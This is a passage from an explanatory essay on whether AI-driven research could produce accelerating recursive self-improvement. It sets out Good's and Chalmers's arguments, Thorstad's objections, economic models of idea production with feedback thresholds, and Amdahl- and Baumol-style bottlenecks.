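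Even if the gain was much smaller than 300, design productivity rose a great deal without setting off an explosion, partly because the work kept growing. ITRS calculated that productivity had to more than double with each generation of manufacturing just to stop design costs from rising exponentially. The number of transistors that factories could put on a chip was growing faster than designers' ability to use them. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports a much higher cost for a recent generation, although it notes that large companies reuse earlier work and that the estimate excludes savings from AI design tools.

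Faster computers also helped less than one might expect. The known exact methods for finding the best arrangement of a chip's parts take exponential time, so doubling a computer's speed may allow an exact search to include only one more yes-or-no choice. Design programs use rules of thumb instead. People still had to decide what the chip should do, and the roadmap describes checking the design as a bottleneck that had "reached crisis proportions". Better design software did little to speed up factory construction.

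Compilers, Engelbart's tools and chip-design software all sped up some of the work needed to improve them and left the rest to people, factories or experiments. Some of the experts whose views Toner and colleagues collected see AI coding tools as a similar step, comparable to the move from writing machine instructions by hand to using modern programming languages. Whether the comparison holds depends on how many of the tasks in a research project AI can take over.

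### The tasks in a research project

Imagine a team that wants to train language models on less text. Its project contains at least six tasks:

| Task | In this project | What AI could do by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decide that saving text matters more than saving chips | Suggest questions, while people choose |
| Forming an idea | Try giving the model easy passages first | Produce plausible ideas |
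| Building | Write code to sort the passages | Most of the work |
| Running | Train twenty small models and restart any that crash | Most of the work for small runs |
| Interpreting | Judge whether a 1 per cent gain is real | Clear results, but not reliably ambiguous ones |
| Deciding what to do next | Scale the idea up, change it or drop it | Often good with a score, poor without one |

Automation has gone furthest in building. A successful machine-learning researcher at Toner and colleagues' workshop in 2025 said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Automation is nearly as advanced in running small experiments, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study showed. Very large training runs are harder to automate because people watch them for signs of trouble and step in. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*,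 found little data on how well AI can do this.

AISI reports that in some projects AI systems also propose ideas and test them. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. That is only part of choosing what to work on, because somebody had already picked the two ideas and decided to judge them by benchmarks.

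Interpretation is also partly automated. Models now grade other models' answers on a massive scale, draw charts and spot patterns across many experiments. But Inc. Russia reported that AISI's leaders told Britain's prime minister in November 2026 that models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own could slow progress. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had the same weakness.

OpenAI labels its own systems using a similar division. In September 2026 it announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the company wants an automated "researcher" by March 2028.

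### AlphaFold and the robot scientist Adam

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does one research task, predicting the shapes of proteins, for almost all of biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 shapes that scientists had already worked out, and in a blind contest in 2020 its predictions were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Two years later, DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

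AlphaFold is a very good research tool in the way a microscope is, because biologists still choose which protein to study and decide what its shape implies and what to test next. Its development included a small feedback loop, since DeepMind trained the final version partly on an earlier version's most confident predictions. But people set up that step, and knowing the shape of an enzyme doesn't help anyone design a better neural network.

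The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, by contrast carried out most of the tasks in a research project, but on one narrow question. Biologists knew that yeast performs certain chemical reactions, but not which genes are responsible. Adam used a computer model of yeast's chemistry and comparisons with other species to guess the genes. To test a guess, it took a yeast strain that lacked the gene, grew it with and without particular nutrients, and compared its growth with that of ordinary yeast. It then analysed the measurements and chose further experiments. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 of the hypotheses.

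People had chosen the question and written the model in which Adam could express its hypotheses, and a technician supplied it with materials. Adam completed the cycle from a hypothesis to a result to the next experiment, but its findings were about yeast and did not help improve the robot itself. A system can therefore do almost all of the research in a field without speeding up its own development. Conversely, a system that does only a small part of AI research can contribute to the next version of itself, as AlphaEvolve did when it shortened the training of Gemini.

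### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" has at least three meanings. Sarma and colleagues use it to mean that AI systems contribute to their own improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. AISI uses the term for full automation, with no human intervention.

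Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean a process that keeps accelerating. This idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the newer term, imagined a "seed AI" that would set off such an explosion.

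Anthropic's work in August 2026 falls into a different category under each definition. The company says its model Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development on models, where "led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

- Claude was helping to build its successor, so this was recursive self-improvement if any contribution counts.
- People still supervised the work and led most of it, so it wasn't if the term requires full automation.
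- If the test is acceleration, the answer depends on what has to accelerate. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's progress over the previous year would earlier have taken two years, and attributed most of the difference to AI, with substantial uncertainty. That is a speed-up, but it doesn't show that progress would keep getting faster with the same staff and chips.

Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either. If a system designs its successors without any help, but each gain is half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), it will never become more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. One reason gains might shrink, according to Salvaggio, is that many copies of one model tend to settle on the same ideas. But Wen and colleagues corrected this simply by assigning their agents different starting directions, and a developer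 might automate that correction.

Authors also disagree about what "self" means in "self-improvement". In a recent experiment at MIT, GPT-6 Astra rewrote some of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. According to Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*, the small model already had the ability but kept getting stuck in reasoning loops. The experiment did not improve Astra itself. Socher, whose company is trying to build self-improving AI, regards training another, smaller model as a very weak form of self-improvement and prefers to call it automated research. He says a fully self-improving system could change everything that shapes it, from its training data to its reinforcement learning, although people would still set its goals.

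The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a proposal by 35 researchers for five levels of self-improving AI, instead of a yes-or-no answer. Safety rules may depend on the definition chosen. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. If any contribution by AI counts, a company that promised to stop before recursive self-improvement would already have broken its promise, but if only full automation counts, it could hand over almost all of its research and still keep its promise.

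## When a feedback loop in research accelerates

Some feedback loops fade out, as the compiler's does after one round, but I. J. Good expected that machines able to design machines would improve faster and faster.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many authors date to 1965, begins by claiming that humanity must soon build an ultraintelligent machine if it is to survive. By this Good means a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument has four steps:

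1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from step 2 and the definition, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. A better machine may be only slightly better, and it may take longer to design than the one before. If the gains keep halving, as in the earlier example that began with 10 per cent, each machine still designs a better one, but the series levels off. Good's argument also needs the premise that each improvement makes the next one easier, by enough to make up for designers having already used the easiest ideas.

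### Chalmers's restatement

In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, Chalmers (2010) states this premise openly. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

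Chalmers argues that people could eventually create human-level AI by simulating the brain, which he considers a kind of machine. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The step to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, depends on whether people can improve the method they used to make the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but people can't refine that process to produce a genius, whereas programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm.

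The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, and each system can make another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. This works only if the 10 per cent gain never shrinks. Chalmers calls this assumption the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says denying it is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument.

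Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, by pointing out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. But Chalmers also shows that a weaker thesis is enough for the argument. It has to hold for only one kind of system, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. It also does not have to be about intelligence, which some psychologists doubt is a single thing. It could be about programming ability, if better programmers can create systems that program better still and if other useful abilities improve along with it.

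### How long each generation takes

The proportionality thesis specifies the size of each gain but not how long each generation takes. If every generation took two years, those 49 generations would take 98 years, and progress would be steady.

Chalmers therefore discusses a separate "speed explosion", which Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research need two years of their own working time for each doubling of computer speed. Once they run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into that period.

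*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability in this kind of process becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. The generations must therefore shorten fast enough, however large the gains are, but if they do, even tiny gains can be enough. In one of the paper's examples, generation $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ units of time and adds only $1/n$ to capability. If the first generation takes a year, all the others fit into roughly the next hundred years, and capability becomes infinite at the end. Such a process can look unremarkable for decades before then. After the first million generations, more than 13 years in, the total gain is only about 14 times the first one.

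### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about growth. Thorstad argues that the Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the proportionality thesis holds over many generations. Thorstad also objects that being intelligent is different from being able to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. They leave the thesis unsupported but don't show that it is false.

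Thorstad also argues that claims of such rapid growth need unusually strong evidence. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Extrapolating rapid growth has misled people before. In 1960 a paper fitted a curve to the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed.

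Bostrom models the speed of progress as the design effort that people and machines apply, divided by the difficulty of making a further improvement. Thorstad accepts the formula but doubts that the difficulty will stay low. For instance, giving a system the whole Library of Congress to learn from might improve it quickly, but developers can do that only once.

The remaining objections are about what could slow growth down:

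- **Ideas get harder to find.** Research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. For each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- **Physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
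- **Bottlenecks.** One component that nobody can speed up may hold back the whole process.
- **Weak returns to computing.** Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

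### Replies to Thorstad

The argument from computing power depends heavily on the scale used to measure intelligence. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers likewise points out that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. An argument about acceleration should therefore use a measure whose scale isn't arbitrary, such as the time it takes to halve the computing needed for a given result.

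Growth must end at physical limits, but it could still speed up for a long time before then. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite intelligence and says only that human intelligence is unlikely to be close to the maximum. Limits on transistors also matter less if the improvements are in software.

One objection is that ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad is right that using machines for research doesn't change which ideas are left. But discoveries can still come faster if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. When AI does the research, each improvement can increase the amount of research but also make the next improvement harder, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, likewise states that an intelligence explosion requires self-improvement to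 outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a forum post announcing a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, answers recent philosophical critics with conceptual and empirical arguments, and concludes that people should take the singularity hypothesis more seriously. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities enough to matter for safety. This middle position fits Thorstad's case, which is strongest against growth that continues until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people. A loop that ran for only three or four doublings would avoid most of the objections and could still have large effects.

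### An equation for discovery

To compare the two effects, we need an equation for how fast research produces new knowledge. The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard one in 1995:

$$\dot A = L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is the stock of knowledge, and $\dot A$ is its rate of change, the amount of new knowledge that appears per year. $L$ is the amount of research labour. A constant in front of the right-hand side would set the units.

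The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) is the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of new knowledge produced each year. If it is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to produce twice as much, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work.

The exponent $\phi$ (phi) is the elasticity of discovery with respect to existing knowledge. If it is positive, earlier discoveries help with later ones, as calculus helped physicists. If it is negative, each discovery leaves fewer to make, as in Thorstad's pond. At zero, the two effects cancel, and a fixed staff adds the same amount of knowledge every year.

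Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this equation to AI. They define $A$ as *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700, so on this measure $A$ rose 700-fold.

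Dividing the equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of knowledge:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

If $\phi$ is less than 1, the bottom of the fraction grows as knowledge accumulates, so growth slows down unless $L$ grows too. For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom must grow at the same rate, which gives

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\, g_L$$

where $g_A$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of knowledge and research labour. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\phi$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, knowledge grows by 8 per cent. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge gradually falls towards zero, although people keep making discoveries.

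### What computer chips show

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors published the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. Their most striking case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad reports their finding that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

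We can use these figures to estimate $\phi$. The period contains about 21.5 doublings of two years each. If the 18-fold rise in the effort needed was spread evenly over them, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research effort per year than the one before, since $1.144^{21.5}$ is about 18. If $\lambda$ is 1, the equation then requires $2^{1-\phi} = 1.144$, so $\phi$ is about 0.8.

Chip research got harder, and with a fixed number of researchers Moore's law would have slowed down. But research effort doubled only about four times while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times, so the extra difficulty was modest compared with the gain. If each doubling of transistors had by itself increased research effort by more than 14 per cent, progress would have sped up even as ideas got harder to find. Chips did not increase research effort this much by themselves, because people still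 did most of the research and had to be hired.

The figure of 0.8 for $\phi$ depends on assuming that $\lambda$ is 1. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, the same history would make $\phi$ about 0.9, so the data on their own can't show which pair of values is right. Cunningham and colleagues report that $\phi$ is below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so knowledge alone has not been enough to make research accelerate in any of them.

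### Adding AI as a researcher

Cunningham and colleagues add AI to the equation. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency now affects discovery in two ways, which we can follow for a 1 per cent rise in $A$:

1. Directly, existing knowledge changes the rate of discovery by $\phi$ per cent.
2. The rise also increases AI capability by $a$ per cent. Each per cent of capability increases discovery by $b$ per cent, so this path adds $a \times b$ per cent.

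The total feedback, $\varepsilon$, is the sum:

$$\varepsilon = \phi + ab$$

With the number of human researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, discovery behaves like $\dot A = kA^{\varepsilon}$, where $k$ is a constant. The growth rate is therefore

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = kA^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as knowledge accumulates. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If $\varepsilon$ is less than 1, growth slows down, and if $\varepsilon$ is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

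Suppose $\phi$ is 0.5 and a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2 per cent more capable. If each 1 per cent gain in capability adds 0.1 per cent to discovery, the total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. AI speeds up research in this case, but the speed-up will fade unless people or compute are added from outside. If each 1 per cent gain adds 0.3 per cent instead, the total is 1.1, and progress keeps accelerating without added people or compute.

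The condition has an advantage over arguments about intelligence because it does not depend on how we measure capability. If we switch to a scale on which every gain is twice as large in percentage terms, $a$ doubles and $b$ halves, so their product stays the same.

### Three strengths of feedback

When knowledge doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of $2^{\varepsilon - 1}$. Everything in the next doubling therefore happens that many times as fast, and the doubling takes $2^{1-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the last one. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year. The table includes a value just above the threshold:

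| Total feedback | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 75 years |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7, 9.1 | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |

At 0.5, knowledge never stops growing, but a thousandfold improvement takes a lifetime. At 1.5, the doubling times form a shrinking series like Solomonoff's. They add up to

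$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.707} \approx 3.4$$

times the first doubling, so in the equation all the doublings, however many, happen within 41 months.

In the row for 1.1, each doubling is only 7 per cent shorter than the last. Nobody could distinguish this from ordinary variation for several years, so the threshold would be hard to detect from outside. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a separate model, which divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. This ratio is similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. In the notation above, it is $ab/(1-\phi)$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ does.

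In Burtsev's model, more staff or compute can make progress faster without changing the ratio, so the speed of progress is not evidence of whether a loop has crossed the threshold. To find out, researchers would have to measure how strongly each generation of AI improves the research on the next and how quickly that research is getting harder.

The model also includes the delay before an improvement in one system helps to build its successor. With a ratio of 1.5, a small gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 in each development cycle, however much research the developers do. If a cycle takes six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double. The simple equation omits this delay, so it becomes unrealistic as the doublings get shorter. At a total feedback of 1.5, the tenth doubling would take about 16 days, which may be less time than developers need to train and test a new model.

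Acceleration can also be temporary. If research nears the limit of what a particular method can achieve, the difficulty rises without bound and the ratio eventually falls below 1. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If the code already runs at half the maximum possible speed, its speed can double only once more. A new kind of AI system might raise the limit, so acceleration could resume.

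Companies also learn from each other, so the whole industry can cross the threshold even when no single company has. For example, if two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own feedback, their gains fade when they work in isolation. If each also benefits from the other's improvements with a strength of 0.5, their combined ratio is 1.1, which a laboratory that measured only its own loop would miss.

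### What full automation would do

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what happens when machines take over every task in research. They replace researchers in Jones's equation with capital, $K$, meaning the machines and computers that now do the work:

$$\dot A = K A^{\phi}$$

People are hard to multiply, but an economy can build more machines out of what it produces, and better ideas let it produce more. In a simplified version, $K$ grows in step with $A$, so we can write $A$ in its place:

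$$\dot A = A^{1+\phi}$$

The total feedback is now $1 + \phi$, which exceeds 1 whenever $\phi > 0$. In words, fully automated research accelerates as long as existing knowledge helps with new discoveries at all. The solution of the equation is

$$A(t) = \left(A_0^{-\phi} - \phi t\right)^{-1/\phi}$$

where $A_0$ is the knowledge at the start. The bracket shrinks to zero at time $t^* = 1/(\phi A_0^{\phi})$, and knowledge becomes infinite. If $\phi$ is 0.5 and $A_0$ is 1, this happens at time 2. The first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, and 3.4 times that is again 2. Aghion and colleagues show that the result also holds when $K$ and $A$ grow separately, because the growth rates of both keep rising.

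They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on any given date. In the other, output becomes infinite by a particular date, as in this equation. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then. The result is more useful for suggesting that growth would keep speeding up until something the equation leaves out limits it.

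The condition $\phi > 0$ looks much weaker than the requirement for human research, which is $\phi > 1$. Chips, with an estimated $\phi$ of 0.8, easily meet the first condition but not the second. Aghion and colleagues are cautious because many growth models and much of the evidence suggest that $\phi$ is low or even negative in the economy as a whole. They distinguish two reasons for this. One is that people need ever longer to learn what others have already discovered, a burden AI might not share. The other is that the best ideas have already been found, which would slow both machines and people.

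Their equation also assumes that $\lambda$ is 1, meaning that doubling the machines doubles the yearly amount of new knowledge. If $\lambda$ is lower, the condition becomes $\phi + \lambda > 1$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\phi$ at 0.3, the total is 0.8, and even fully automated research would slow down. The result also depends on every task being automated, since one task that still needs scarce people can limit the rest.

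### Estimates of the returns to software research

Building more machines takes factories and years, so many researchers ask instead whether AI could accelerate through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips do twice as much of it. Research labour then grows in step with $A$, and progress accelerates if $\phi + \lambda > 1$. We can rearrange this as

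$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1$$

This fraction, the *return to research* $r$, already appeared in the formula for steady growth. It is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles once. If $r$ is 2, each doubling of effort eventually brings two doublings of efficiency, which then supply more effort than went in. If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling of effort eventually brings only half a doubling of efficiency, so each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

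Two works have shaped this debate: a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, *Estimating idea production*, and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues cite both for the finding that in software and AI, as in other industries, knowledge does not by itself make research accelerate. This means $\phi$ is below 1, and progress would slow if a fixed number of human researchers worked without help. The finding does not settle whether automated research would accelerate, because that also depends on $\lambda$.

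Under steady growth, $r$ is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it without knowing $\lambda$ or $\phi$. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

This is exactly on the threshold. The natural logarithms turn yearly multiples into growth rates. This result applies only if AI does all the research. While research still depends heavily on people and experiments, the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that in 2026 it was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

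An estimate of 1 leaves the matter undecided, because small changes in the assumptions move it to either side. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The next table shows the return that each implies if research effort triples every year, and if it only doubles:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return if effort triples | Return if effort doubles |
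|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All of model development | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All of model development, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The returns range from 0.4 to 3.3, so the data are compatible with a loop that soon fades and with one that accelerates strongly.

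Research effort is as hard to measure as efficiency. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but they include people who don't do research. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. To combine staff and chips into one measure, economists need to know how much companies spend on each, which the companies don't publish. How much compute AI agents use for research is even less certain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this share is now large, total research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, and estimates based on earlier years would no longer apply.

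The method relies on steady growth. It compares averages over several years in which efficiency and effort both rose at roughly constant rates. If a feedback loop started to accelerate, those rates would no longer be constant.

Past progress may also overstate what better software could achieve without more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones, as the first two rows of the table suggest. Such improvements have their full effect only when developers also have more compute for training. Cunningham and colleagues model the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by compute. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then stop at the ceiling, however high the measured return had been while compute was growing. But they also suggest that Gundlach's finding may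 have arisen because researchers expected to have larger computers and developed algorithms to suit them. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers might look for a different kind of improvement, and past progress gives little information about how many of those there are.

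## Bottlenecks when only part of research is automated

While people still do some research tasks, or the work needs something AI cannot supply, those parts can limit the speed of the whole.

### If nine tenths of the work gets faster

Suppose a project takes one researcher ten weeks. Nine weeks go on writing code, running experiments and drawing charts, and one week goes on deciding what the results mean. AI then makes the nine weeks of work ten times faster. That work now takes 0.9 weeks, the project takes 1.9, and the researcher finishes projects 5.3 times as fast as before. If a share $s$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

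$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If AI can do nine weeks of the work in a ten-week research project, the project will still take a week even if AI does its part instantly, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 10. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The limit is 2 if AI does half the work, and 100 if it does 99 per cent. Raising the automated share from 90 to 99 per cent therefore increases the limit tenfold, as much as raising it from zero to 90 per cent does.

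The calculation assumes that the researcher uses the time saved to start the next project. A laboratory with nine engineers and one scientist may not be able to do this. If every project needs a week of work that only the scientist can do, making the engineers ten times faster won't produce any more projects.

### When the mix of work can change

Fixed proportions are too strict for most research. If experiments become almost free, a researcher can run twenty instead of two, and clearer results may need less thought. Economists often describe this flexibility with a *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* function:

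$$R = \left(s\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-s)\,J^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$R$ is research output, $C$ is the amount of work of the kind AI speeds up, and $J$ is the amount of human judgement. Each is measured relative to its starting level, so all three begin at 1. At the start, $C$ takes up a share $s$ of the researcher's time, here 0.9. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma), describes how easily one input can replace the other. If the time needed for a unit of judgement rises by 1 per cent relative to the time needed for a unit of $C$, the researcher uses about $\sigma$ per cent more $C$ for each unit of judgement.

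When $\sigma$ is 0, the proportions are fixed. When it is below 1, the inputs are *complements*, and with a fixed amount of judgement no quantity of experiments can raise output above a certain ceiling. When it is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and enough experiments can make up for any shortage of judgement. Here is the speed-up if the researcher always divides their time in the best way:

| Elasticity of substitution | 90 per cent of the work ten times faster | 90 per cent of the work infinitely fast |
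|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 7.9 | No limit |
| 2 | 9.1 | No limit |

In the second row, unlimited experiments make each hour of judgement ten times as productive, and the researcher also has ten times as many hours for it, for a combined factor of 100. The elasticity changes the result of a tenfold improvement by less than a factor of two. It matters far more to whether an intelligence explosion happens, since in that case the speed of the automated work keeps rising.

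### Baumol's cost disease in research

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises quickly often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones grow. Farms produce far more food per worker than before, but farming's share of national income has shrunk. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, so concerts have become expensive compared with food. This effect, known as Baumol's *cost disease*, implies that growth depends heavily on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

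Aghion and colleagues apply this to the production of ideas. In their model, research consists of many complementary tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. As machines become abundant, the people's tasks come to limit research. With $L$ researchers and a share $\alpha$ of tasks automated, research output can never exceed

$$L\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

When $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 90 per cent of tasks are automated, the ceiling is $100L$, as in the table. A one-time increase in the share of tasks automated raises the level of research but not the long-run growth rate of knowledge, as long as existing knowledge alone can't sustain growth.

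Suppose instead that automation continues, with machines taking over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year. The same people concentrate on fewer tasks, and with $\sigma$ at 0.5 their effective research effort grows by about 10 per cent a year without any hiring. Knowledge can then grow steadily, but its growth rate does not keep rising. In this model, growth explodes only if machines take over every task. But when the elasticity is exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues find that automating half the tasks can be enough for explosive growth, provided that ideas raise output strongly.

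### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of national income, roughly half of what workers earn, income would rise by less than 20 per cent, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. The calculation holds the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, so the gain would be larger if workers moved to them.

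Jones and Tonetti find that machines have historically helped most when they spread to new tasks. In American private business, the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. But they estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They used ChatGPT to judge which tasks were automated in each year, a step they call heroic. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure falls to 57 per cent, which is still more than half of the growth.

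In one simulated economy, automation produces more ideas, which in turn produce more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above the earlier trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, and every essential task can eventually be automated, incomes become infinite before 2060, though growth explodes only as the last bottlenecks disappear. If 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve.

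These simulations concern the whole economy and may understate what could happen inside an AI company. The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks together. But a company with a bottleneck has a strong reason to direct its research there. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI. Both objections seem right, although a bottleneck may still be hard to remove even with a lot of research money.

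### The human part may shrink quickly

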